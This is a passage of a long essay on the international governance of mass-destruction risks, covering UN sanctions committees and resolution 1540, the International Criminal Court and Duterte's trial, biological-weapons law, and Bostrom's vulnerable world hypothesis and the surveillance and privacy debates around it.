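The Ombudsperson deals with only one list. The Council keeps others, including those for Libya, Haiti, South Sudan, Yemen, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and North Korea. People on those lists can write to a "focal point", an office in the UN secretariat that the Council created in 2006 to pass petitions on to governments. In July 2024 the Council adopted a reform proposed by Malta and the United States. According to the UN Security Council (2024), the focal point now talks to petitioners, gathers information and writes a report. But the committee for each list still decides, so a single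 government can keep someone on it.

This gap affects people listed over weapons programmes. In July 2009 the Council's North Korea committee listed five people, including the director of the country's General Bureau of Atomic Energy. A person accused of helping to build a nuclear bomb therefore has less protection than one accused of financing Al-Qaida. This probably makes little difference to a senior official, whose government can speak for him, but a trader in a third country who sold a banned pump may have nobody to do so.

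A dispute over a different nuclear list has also disrupted the committees. In September 2025 the Council's old sanctions on Iran came back into force under a "snapback" clause, but China and Russia consider this invalid and do not recognize the Iran committee. Council members choose the chairs of all the committees as a package, so no committee had a chair in the first half of 2026, according to the *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent monitoring group. The group notes that chairs normally manage requests to add or remove names. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports protests by the elected members after eight months of deadlock.

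The country holding the Council's monthly presidency handled urgent tasks, so work continued. The committee for Al-Qaida and Islamic State listed Al-Khatouni in March, and three names came off its list on 24 October, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). But requiring consensus protects listed people poorly, because disagreement among members keeps them on the list as well as blocking new listings.

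### Which limits came from outside

The Al-Qaida list had one important limit from the start, the need for consensus. The Security Council added most of the others later, several after courts had begun to object.

| Limit | Date | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus for each listing | 1999 | Part of the committee's original design |
| Exemptions for food, rent and medicine | December 2002 | Governments had complained about hardship |
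| Focal point for petitions | December 2006 | Governments wanted fairer procedures, and Kadi's appeal was pending |
| Published summaries of reasons | June 2008 | Kadi's appeal was still pending |
| Ombudsperson | December 2009 | 15 months after Kadi's first victory |
| Removal unless all members object | June 2011 | Nine months after his second victory, in the lower court |

These dates alone are not proof that the judges caused the reforms, since world leaders had also asked for fair and clear procedures at a UN summit in 2005, and a group of smaller states campaigned for them. But the resolution that created the Ombudsperson mentioned "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to the sanctions, and the Council gave an Ombudsperson only to the list that courts had ruled against most often. The Council's Iraq list still has no Ombudsperson, although the European Court of Human Rights ruled against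 Switzerland over it in 2016.

The Council faced this pressure because it depended on European states to freeze the money. An authority with its own police and bank could have ignored a court in Luxembourg. Hamilton wanted the union to act without the states' help, but Kadi was protected only because the Council needed that help.

### Resolution 1540 and the laws it requires

The Council chose a different method for weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 and early 2004, investigators exposed a network through which the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold uranium-enrichment equipment to Libya and other countries. The main arms treaties bound governments, but many of Khan's suppliers were private businessmen. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for the network, and Malaysia did not pass a general law controlling such exports until 2010.

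The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. It forbids states to help "non-State actors" (people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority) get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using these weapons. They must account for dangerous materials, guard them and control their export. The resolution does not cover a government's own weapons.

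Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the resolution regulates individuals through states, but it also binds states outside the convention and covers security and exports in more detail.

Most states have at least begun to comply. The committee that monitors the resolution counted about 140 states with laws against such weapons in 2011, up from 65 in 2006. By 2022 about 185 of the 193 UN members had sent it at least one report. These figures are weak evidence of enforcement, since a country may have a good law but no inspector who can recognize a centrifuge part. Controls on biological materials have generally lagged behind those on nuclear and chemical ones.

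The committee can do little about a government that is slow to pass the required laws. It records each country's laws in a standard table, writes to governments, visits those that invite it and matches requests for help with donors. It can't impose a fine or order an inspection. It could report a state to the Council, which could then impose sanctions, but the Council has never punished a state simply for failing to pass these laws. That restraint is understandable when a poor country has few customs officers, but it also gives a careless state little reason to fear punishment.

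Resolution 2663 of 2022 extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032 and called for a full review by December 2027. The mandate covers only the committee and its experts, and the duties of states have no end date.

### Fifteen states as a world legislature

Resolution 1540 was the second resolution in which the Council made general law for all states. The first was resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, which ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime. Much of this order came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. The other states had been free to decline the treaty, but now had to follow many of its central rules.

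Critics object that the Charter gave the Council the job of dealing with particular crises rather than making general rules. States make those by treaty, and each can refuse to sign. At the Council's public debate on resolution 1540 in April 2004, India warned against combining law-making with the power of enforcement. Pakistan, then an elected member, argued that 15 states could not legislate for all the others. It also saw a conflict of interest, because the five members with vetoes were nuclear powers that were slow to disarm. Pakistan had its own reasons to dislike new rules after the Khan affair, but the objection is sound because voters do not elect the Council and a permanent member can block any rule that would inconvenience it.

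Defenders reply that the Charter does not limit a "threat to the peace" to a single crisis. Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for peace so that the UN can act promptly, and every member accepted this when it joined. Treaties take years to negotiate and do not bind countries that refuse to sign, which may be where a weapons dealer chooses to operate. The resolution also lets each parliament write its own statute. Its sponsors consulted many states outside the Council. China had opposed wording about intercepting shipments, and the sponsors dropped it. Pakistan voted for the final text.

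Urgency justifies resolution 1540 better in its first few years than over the next fifty. In 2004 nobody could say how many other networks like Khan's existed, and a treaty might have come too late. But a rule that the Council makes in an emergency can outlast the emergency, because any permanent member can veto its repeal. Repealing resolution 1540 would take nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members, so any one of them could keep it in force even if every other country wanted it repealed.

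The Council could have avoided this by making the duties themselves expire after perhaps ten years, to leave time for a treaty. Each permanent member would then have had the opposite power, to end a worldwide rule against private nuclear and biological weapons by vetoing its renewal. Governments that had already passed the required laws would probably have kept them, but the countries that had never acted on the rule, where it was most needed, would no longer have had to pass any.

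## The International Criminal Court: power to judge without power to arrest

Unlike the Security Council's sanctions committees, the International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people before it punishes them. Holding high office is no defence, and the court can send a former president to prison for life, but it has no police and depends on states for every arrest. Article 1 of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, gives it jurisdiction over persons. Article 25 limits this to human beings, so the court cannot try a company.

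States agreed on the court's statute in 1998, and it took effect on 1 July 2002. The court has 18 judges and 125 member states, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel have not joined. It is roughly a permanent version of the Nuremberg tribunal that Baruch invoked in 1946, but without occupying armies to enforce its orders.

### The limits a case has to pass

Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, went on trial on 30 November 2026 over killings in his campaign against drugs. The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors describe as a sample of a much higher toll (Corder, 2026, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court over drug crackdown*). Duterte denies authorizing unlawful killings. His case has already tested most of the court's limits.

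The court can try only four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, since July 2018, aggression. National courts try ordinary murders, however many there are. Murder becomes a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or organization. This definition is central to Duterte's defence, because his lawyers deny that any such policy existed.

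The court also needs a state's consent, which the state gives in advance by joining. It can prosecute crimes committed by a member's nationals or on a member's territory. The Philippines joined in November 2011 and left in March 2019, and the charges against Duterte cover exactly that period. His lawyers argued that the court had lost its power over him because the formal investigation began only after the country had left. The judges rejected this argument in October 2025. Otherwise, any leader who heard that an investigation was coming could have escaped it by withdrawing from the court.

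The UN Security Council can give the court jurisdiction without a country's consent by referring the country to it, as it did with Sudan's Darfur region in 2005 and Libya in 2011. It can also suspend a case for a year at a time. Three of the Council's five permanent members have not joined the court, yet they can vote to put other countries' citizens under its jurisdiction and veto any referral of their own country.

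Under the rule of complementarity, the court must leave a case to any state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. The Philippines invoked this rule in November 2021, but the judges decided in January 2023 that its inquiries covered too little of what had happened, and an appeal panel agreed by three votes to two. In 2013 the judges let Libya try Abdullah al-Senussi, Muammar Gaddafi's intelligence chief, but not Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, partly because a militia was holding him and the government could not bring him to court. A Libyan court later sentenced al-Senussi to death, a penalty the International Criminal Court may not impose.

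The prosecutor must satisfy judges at every stage, and the required proof rises:

| Step | What the prosecutor must show | Duterte's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening an investigation that no state or Security Council vote has requested | A reasonable basis to proceed | September 2021 |
| Arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed the crime | March 2025 |
| Confirmation of charges | Substantial grounds to believe it | April 2026 |
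| Conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Verdict unlikely before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial* (2026) |

Pre-trial judges take the first three decisions, three different judges hold the trial, and five more hear any appeal. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, won his appeal in June 2018, two years after the trial judges convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity. By then he had spent ten years in custody. Duterte is 81, and Xinhua's *Former Philippine President Duterte pleads not guilty at ICC trial* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the court refused to grant him release on grounds of age and health.

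Governments choose the people who run the court. Each member state has one vote in the Assembly of States Parties, which elects the judges for nine years, according to the International Criminal Court's *The Court Today* (2024). Judges can't stand for a second term, so they don't need to please anyone to win one. To remove a judge, two-thirds of the other judges must recommend it and two-thirds of the member states must agree. A simple majority of the member states can remove the prosecutor, who has more power than the judges to choose targets. Karim Khan, the prosecutor since 2021, went on leave in May 2025 during an inquiry into alleged sexual misconduct, which he denied. The court had ousted him by September 2026, according to Quell's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026).

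Voters thus have only indirect influence on the court, and none at all in countries without free elections, whose governments still have a vote.

### Which weapons the statute covers

The delegates who wrote the statute in 1998 made it a war crime to use poison or poison gas. They left out nuclear weapons because the nuclear powers would not accept a ban. Some other states then objected to outlawing the weapons of poor countries while sparing those of rich ones, so the delegates dropped an explicit ban on biological weapons too.

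A commander who destroyed a city with a nuclear bomb could still face charges of deliberately attacking civilians. France, a nuclear-armed member of the court, tried to rule this out by declaring that the article on war crimes applies only to conventional weapons. The court's statute allows no reservations, so the judges might ignore the declaration.

Belgium later proposed adding four kinds of weapon to the list. The members added three by consensus in December 2017 and left out landmines, as the Coalition for the ICC's *Summary Day Nine* records. One of the new war crimes is using weapons that contain "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins".

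This amendment took effect on 2 April 2020, and lagen.nu's *Amendment to the Statute of the International Criminal Court, amended article 8* (2017) lists New Zealand among its 30 parties, about a quarter of the court's members. The United States and Russia, whose Cold War biological weapons programmes were the largest in history, would have to join the court before they could ratify it.

If a member state has not accepted the amendment, the court may not prosecute its nationals for the new crime, or anyone who commits it on that state's territory. The statute gives no such exemption to states that never joined. Heller argues in *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties* that their nationals should be liable. If he is right, a government can better shield its soldiers from this charge by joining the court and rejecting the amendment than by staying outside.

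The amendment's larger gap in preventing mass destruction is that it covers only the use of a biological weapon, and only in an armed conflict. A laboratory director who makes and stores a forbidden pathogen in peacetime has committed no crime under the statute. If someone released it on a city, prosecutors might be able to prove a crime against humanity, but many people could already be dead.

### A treaty against making the weapons

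The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological arms, began work on this gap in 1996, before the court existed. Its *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing* proposed making it an international crime for any person to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons. It would also be a crime to order the work, give it substantial help or threaten to use the weapons. The drafters were three lawyers, including Crawford and Dugard, and the program's two directors, the biologist Matthew Meselson and the arms-control scholar Julian Robinson.

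National courts would hold the trials. Suppose the laboratory director's own government is protecting her, and she flies to a conference in a country that has ratified the proposed convention. That country would have to prosecute her or extradite her to another that would, even though she is a foreigner and made the pathogen elsewhere. The Biological Weapons Convention provides no way to prosecute her when her own state is complicit. Treaties against hijacking and torture already impose the same duty to prosecute or extradite. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London in October 1998 on a Spanish warrant, though Britain eventually sent him home on health grounds.

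The drafters had to decide how minor an offence the convention should cover. Meselson (1998), in *Refinement of draft covention*, asked his colleagues whether they should copy the court's emphasis on war crimes that are part of a plan or a large-scale pattern. He noted that without such a threshold, the convention would cover even minor uses of these weapons. But the threshold might make it hard for prosecutors to charge a lone scientist who had made one dangerous culture.

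The draft convention would not need a new world authority that could become oppressive. But it would let prosecutors in many countries charge foreigners, and some of those prosecutors take orders from their governments. Because a vaccine researcher may handle the same pathogens as a weapons maker, a hostile state could arrest her on the pretext that she was making weapons. The International Criminal Court's pre-trial judges exist partly to stop such cases. States have never adopted the draft, and even if they did, it would do little about suspects who stay in their own countries.

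### Warrants that states executed or ignored

By early 2026 the court had issued over 60 arrest warrants, and 32 suspects were still at large, according to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*. Others had died, and just over 20 had entered the court's detention centre. The same source lists 13 convictions and 4 acquittals. Five of the convictions were for tampering with witnesses in a single case. In more than two decades, the court had convicted fewer than ten people of atrocities, all of them from rebel groups or militias.

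With few exceptions, the court can't try an absent suspect, so a government that refuses to make an arrest also prevents the trial. A government can also block evidence. The prosecutor dropped the case against Uhuru Kenyatta, then president of Kenya, in December 2014 after complaining that his government had withheld records.

Duterte's arrest depended on a political quarrel. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had said the Philippines would not help the court, but his alliance with the Duterte family collapsed. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila airport and put him on a plane to the Netherlands the same day.

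In March 2023 the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. In October 2025 he visited Tajikistan, a member state with a duty to arrest him, and left freely. The judges can report a member that fails to comply to the Assembly, which has no power to fine it, or in some cases to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The judges criticized Tajikistan in March 2026. On 20 November Tajikistan gave notice that it was leaving the court, according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026).

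Secret warrants work better than public ones against people who travel. German police arrested Khaled El Hishri, a former senior official of a Libyan prison, in July 2025 on a warrant the judges had kept secret. Parliamentarians for Global Action reports that he was in The Hague by December.

### Withdrawals and sanctions

Tajikistan is one of seven countries that have begun to leave. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their departure in 2025 and accused the court of "neocolonial repression". Chad, Venezuela and the Pacific island state of Naoero (formerly Nauru) followed in 2026. A withdrawal takes a year and does not cancel duties that arose earlier. Hungary had also decided to leave but reversed its decision, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026). If all seven leave, 118 members will remain.

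The four departures of 2026 came after the United States started a campaign in July to dismantle the court. Chad's foreign minister said an American official had asked his country by phone to reconsider its membership. Tajikistan had its own reason, the dispute over Putin, so American pressure probably doesn't explain every departure.

The United States objects to warrants for Israeli leaders, including Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and to an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan, although the prosecutor set the American part of that investigation aside in 2021. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the United States wants the court to try only nationals of its members. Supporters of the present rule point out that Kenya needs no American consent to try an American who commits murder there, and that it may share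 this power with a court it has joined. The argument is sound for ordinary soldiers, but less clearly so for a sitting head of government, whom a foreign national court normally may not try.

In *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* (Akane, 2026), the court's president, Tomoko Akane, described the pressure on its staff. Since February 2025 the United States had imposed sanctions on 13 judges and prosecution officials, including Akane and eight of the other 17 judges. In December 2025 a Moscow court had sentenced nine of the ICC's elected officials. Akane gave her speech by video, and the member states moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because of sanctions and visa restrictions.

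On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the court itself. From 7 April 2027 they will punish companies and individuals who provide it with services, which could leave it without banks or software. Three of the judges are suing the American government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Like Kadi, they are asking a court to lift sanctions that a political body imposed without a trial.

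### Whom the dependence on states protects

Some defenders of the court regard its lack of police as the best safeguard against abuse of its power. If a prosecutor brought absurd charges, nobody would make the arrests, and if the court offended enough of its members, it would lose their money and cooperation. This check is strong because it works even if the judges are biased or corrupt. The Clark–Sohn plan's courts would have been much harder to resist because they would have had a world police force and army behind them.

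The court's dependence on states for arrests protects only people who have a government on their side. It did not protect Laurent Gbagbo, who lost power in Ivory Coast in April 2011 after refusing to accept an election defeat. His successor's government wanted him gone and sent him to The Hague that November. The judges acquitted him in 2019 because the prosecution's evidence was too weak. Duterte, too, must now rely on the judges. When the authorities at home want a defendant gone, the standards of proof and the right to appeal protect him far more than the court's lack of police does.

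Critics argue that the court exempts the powerful, and its record largely supports them. Until 2022, all the suspects it had publicly named were African. Fatou Bensouda, the Gambian lawyer who was prosecutor from 2012 to 2021, replied that the crimes were undisputed and the victims deserved justice. Several African governments had also asked for the investigations. These points rebut the charge that the court invented cases, but they don't explain why people in stronger countries escaped. The later warrants for Putin and Netanyahu show that the judges will now name such people. Both men remain free, although they have to plan their travel around the court's member states.

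Giving the court its own police would not solve this, because no police force could arrest the president of a nuclear power without risking a war. But even without police, the court could expect help arresting members of a private group that was making a pathogen. Almost every government would want them caught, since an epidemic could reach its own people. The Rome Statute would first have to make it a crime to produce the pathogen, however.

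## Bostrom's preventive policing and the argument from easy mass destruction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a system in which the police watch everybody all the time and intervene before an attack, unlike the International Criminal Court, which tries people for what they have already done. He argues that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, civilization would probably not survive without such preventive policing. He doesn't claim that anyone has made such an invention, or that the world should start building the system now.

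### If a nuclear bomb took only glass, metal and a battery

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only states have managed to produce, as far as anyone knows. It was luck that a bomb turned out to be so hard to build. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that it would be when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that it had been easy, and that anyone could destroy a city by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

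Szilard would have tried to keep this secret. But few physicists would have agreed to stop publishing without being told why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Even if he had persuaded the American government to close every physics department, the dismissed students would have wondered why, some would have worked it out, and one of them would eventually have told somebody. Scientists abroad would also have made the same discovery.

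A ban on the materials would have failed too. The police could have seized batteries and closed glass factories, but people would have hidden some batteries, and broken glass would have remained for decades. No authority could have held the monopoly over glass that the planners of 1946 wanted over uranium.

Deterrence works on most people, but among billions, a few would destroy a city even if it cost them their lives, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". He mentions Al-Qaida and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

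In the optimistic version of his story, people flee the cities and live without glass or electricity, while police raid homes and perhaps shoot anyone who has forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, civil wars with nuclear weapons go on until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The story is a convincing argument that no government can control how hard nature makes it to build a weapon, but it isn't evidence that such a powerful weapon could be easy to make. Bostrom considers that an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it couldn't. His main real-world worry is biology, where a published laboratory result might one day let people with basic training make a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions.

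### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

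1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime.
2. States have no reliable way to solve their gravest common problems, especially where national security is at stake.
3. People and governments have very varied motives. Many mostly pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

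Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of 8 billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza.

Easy weapons of mass destruction are only one kind of black ball. A technology might instead reward the government that strikes first, give billions of people an incentive to do small harms that add up, or cause a disaster by accident. Preventive policing helps mainly against easy weapons. It might make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax and conscript their people efficiently.

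Bostrom considers two alternatives to more policing and global governance, and thinks neither is enough. He thinks ending technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours avoiding some research, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. He also thinks making people kinder would help only a little, and estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce the risk from weapons that are easy to make by only 5 or 10 percent.

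That estimate follows from uncertainty about how many attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose the number could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, and suppose 10,000 people are willing to attack. Halving that group to 5,000 prevents disaster only if the weapon requires more than 5,000 attackers. The full range spans four factors of ten, and the part above 5,000 covers about 0.3 of one, so the risk falls by about 7.5 percent.

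### How reliable the police would have to be

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. If each of them tried once to devastate civilization, the expected number of successes would be below one only if each attempt had, on average, less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of succeeding.

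Even this standard is too low. If one attempt in 8,000 succeeded on average, the chance of at least one success would still be about 63 percent. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the police could let through only about one attempt in 800,000.

If the weapons were weaker, the police could fail to stop more of the 8,000 attempts before deaths reached Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion. The table shows how many attempts would have to succeed to reach that threshold.

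| Deaths from each successful attack | Successes that reach the threshold | Share of attempts the police must stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1,200 | More than 85% |
| 10 million | 120 | More than 98.5% |
| 100 million | 12 | More than 99.85% |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | More than 99.98% |

Ordinary policing might come close to what the first row requires if the weapon took weeks to prepare, but nothing like it would achieve what the last row requires. The argument for watching everybody therefore depends heavily on how many people one attacker could kill, which nobody knows.

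The figure of one in a million is also a guess, though not an absurd one. Investigators have attributed about half a dozen airliner crashes since 1980 to pilots who crashed on purpose. The profession has several hundred thousand members and screens them. But a pilot willing to kill 150 strangers may not want to kill a billion people, and many of those who want to kill that many would be too disorganized to try.

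### The High-tech Panopticon

To illustrate what very intensive surveillance might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, it sends them to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

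He gives this system several limits:

- Software blurs intimate parts of the body.
- Faces and names can stay hidden until an investigation needs them.
- The work is divided among several monitoring stations.
- Both software and people watch the officers to prevent abuse.

In a note, Bostrom suggests another safeguard, a kind of jury. The system would send an anonymous recording to 100 random citizens, and officials would see it in full only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. If each citizen had a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an innocent scene, and they judged independently, only about 3 percent of such scenes would reach the officials. But the software would still select which recordings the citizens saw.

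These limits protect people from an officer who snoops much better than from a bad government. Bostrom doesn't describe a judge who must approve interventions, a way to appeal them, or a list of forbidden acts. Whoever defines "suspicious" for the software could include political meetings without changing the cameras.

False alarms would also be common. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, officers would have to review about 22 million recordings a day. At five minutes each, this would take some 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. The world could afford that many, but each officer would review recordings of nearly a hundred innocent people a day.

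Bostrom also mentions the cruder measure of locking up anyone who, judging by unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. A milder version would keep people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment, or make only people on a watch list wear the tags.

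### What $140 a person would buy

Bostrom writes that if the system's cost fell to about $140 a person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. Whether this is true depends on how one measures GDP. Converting each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates gives a smaller world GDP than adjusting for purchasing power, because a dollar buys more in poor countries.

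| Year | Annual cost at $140 each | Share of GDP at market exchange rates | Share of GDP at purchasing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $1.09 trillion | 1.2% of about $88 trillion | 0.8% of about $140 trillion |
| 2025 | $1.15 trillion | Just under 1% of about $117 trillion | 0.6% of about $205 trillion |

When Bostrom published the claim, it was true only at purchasing power parity. It has since become true at market exchange rates too, but partly because of inflation. If the $140 had risen with American prices to about $175, the cost in 2025 would again have been 1.2 percent at market rates. The right figure is probably between the two measures, because cameras and computer chips sell at world prices while officers in poor countries earn local wages.

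The error is small and doesn't affect his argument much, since he was describing a possible future price. The distribution of the cost is a bigger problem. In a country that produces $700 a person, $140 is a fifth of output, so rich countries would have to pay for surveillance in poor ones.

### States as the police

Bostrom would have each state monitor and police its own people, and some form of global governance would compel reluctant states to do so. Like resolution 1540, this would regulate individuals through states, but the states' duties would be far more intrusive and could be enforced.

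Bostrom argues that if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, the world could not accept even one state without the necessary controls. A democracy that refused them because its constitution protects privacy would, in this respect, be like a failed state that shelters pirates. Hamilton's objection to governing through states applies fully here, because a state that refuses to put cameras on its citizens might have nuclear weapons.

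The paper is vague about who would compel compliance. It might be a strong international institution or, for this argument alone, a superpower dominant enough to impose a system on everyone else in an emergency. Bostrom warns that if a bad ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end permanently, because nobody could try an alternative elsewhere.

Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, which he puts at more than 99 percent of the population when he defines the problem. That includes mass murder but not criticism of the government. A camera records both, however, so enforcing the limit would depend on the people who control the recordings.

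Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger is clear, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new scientific result within days of its publication. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that such an architecture would be "difficult to dismantle" and too useful to anyone who wanted to abuse it. To reduce the risk of abuse, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to all give permission before the system can operate. Cryptography would enforce this separation of powers, but a government that controlled all the parties could still get around it.

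The hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, but Bostrom expressly leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger.

### Hughes's inspectors and Huemer's missing alternative

Twelve years earlier, Hughes (2007) had proposed less intrusive measures in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy had called on scientists to give up dangerous lines of research in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). Hughes shared Joy's fears but thought that no government would accept a ban, because the same research could cure diseases and provide defences. He wanted international agencies to monitor laboratories, materials and scientific publications, and uncooperative states to face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

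Hughes saw that inspection would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because dangerous biological work fits into a very small building. He therefore relied partly on ordinary people, including trade unionists, campaigners and journalists, who in an open society can notice a strange illness or a secretive laboratory and raise the alarm. Although liberty and security usually conflict, here liberty helps security, because a government that silences its critics also loses its best informants. Public vigilance works less well against one person in a rented room, who has no colleagues to report him.

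The philosopher Michael Huemer had long considered the arguments against libertarianism weak. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, a blog post, described one that he found hard to answer. He reasoned as follows:

1. If humanity lasts another million years at its present size, about 100 trillion people will live. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore costs 100 million lives on average.
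2. Technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper, and people can turn almost all of it to bad ends.
3. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything.
4. Among 8 billion people, at least one will want to.

Huemer expected humanity to last about a day after that. He listed tight control of particular technologies, better defences and the end of privacy as possible responses. The first two might fail because nobody can foresee every threat and destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. He left a fourth option blank for readers to fill in.

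One reader suggested making manufacturers liable for what their customers do, so that manufacturers would investigate every buyer. This could work for weapons that kill dozens. It would be a weaker incentive for companies that sell pathogens, because no company could pay for a million deaths, and a company that can lose no more than it owns has less reason to spend money on checks. Other readers objected that governments have killed far more people than lone madmen. Huemer agreed, but replied that this fact doesn't reduce the danger from madmen. He added that under his third option the watchers should monitor government officials most of all. Monitoring officials is a better limit than blurring faces, provided that someone outside the government sees the recordings.

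His third step is the weakest. The trend toward cheaper and more powerful tools could stop before one person can destroy everything, and defences also become cheaper. His rule that attack beats defence comes from missiles. Disease is different in some ways, since clean indoor air would protect people against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has invented yet.

### Whether surveillance violates a right to privacy

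In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu deny that people have a moral right to privacy. The book argues that humanity needs moral improvement, perhaps by biological means, to survive its own technology. In a review, Hauskeller (2012) noted that a right to privacy would stand in the way of more state surveillance. He conceded that Persson and Savulescu might be right about curtailing liberty but found it hard to accept.

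In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Persson and Savulescu (2022) define the right to privacy narrowly, as a right that other people do not acquire information you want to keep to yourself. They argue that people can only have duties about actions, and that acquiring information is something that happens to a person, as when you open your eyes and see what is in front of you. Nobody can therefore have a duty not to acquire information, so nobody can have a right that others not acquire it. They add that an all-knowing God would constantly violate everyone's privacy, yet believers consider God morally perfect.

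Jan Christoph Bublitz objected, giving the examples of a stalker and a man who stares at a woman lying naked and helpless in the street. Persson and Savulescu replied in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement* that the man does wrong by exploiting her misfortune, whatever he learns from it. They argued that a state may ban stalking because someone who follows a stranger for days is probably planning harm. They also complained that Bublitz meant something else by privacy, a right against "the unlicensed collection and use of private information".

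Bublitz's definition is more useful for judging a government. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, also attacks the argument from God. He points out that an all-powerful God could choose not to look, and that a good God would look only with a strong enough reason. The example would then show at most that other concerns can override the right to privacy.

Even if Persson and Savulescu are correct, their argument gives the High-tech Panopticon little support. They assume that people have rights over their bodies and property, and accept that laws protecting privacy can be justified. A state that forces a camera onto someone's neck and arrests him for what the camera records does much more than acquire information. It would still have to show that the danger was great enough to justify this, which is roughly what Lundgren's view requires too.

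Even if people's morals could be improved as they hope, stupid or incompetent people with powerful weapons would still be dangerous. John Harris raised this objection, and *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* accepts it. Huemer doubted that such methods would be reliable enough even against the wicked. He told a reader that upbringing already makes murder rare, but not rare enough for a world in which any of 8 billion people could kill everyone.

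### The danger from the authority itself

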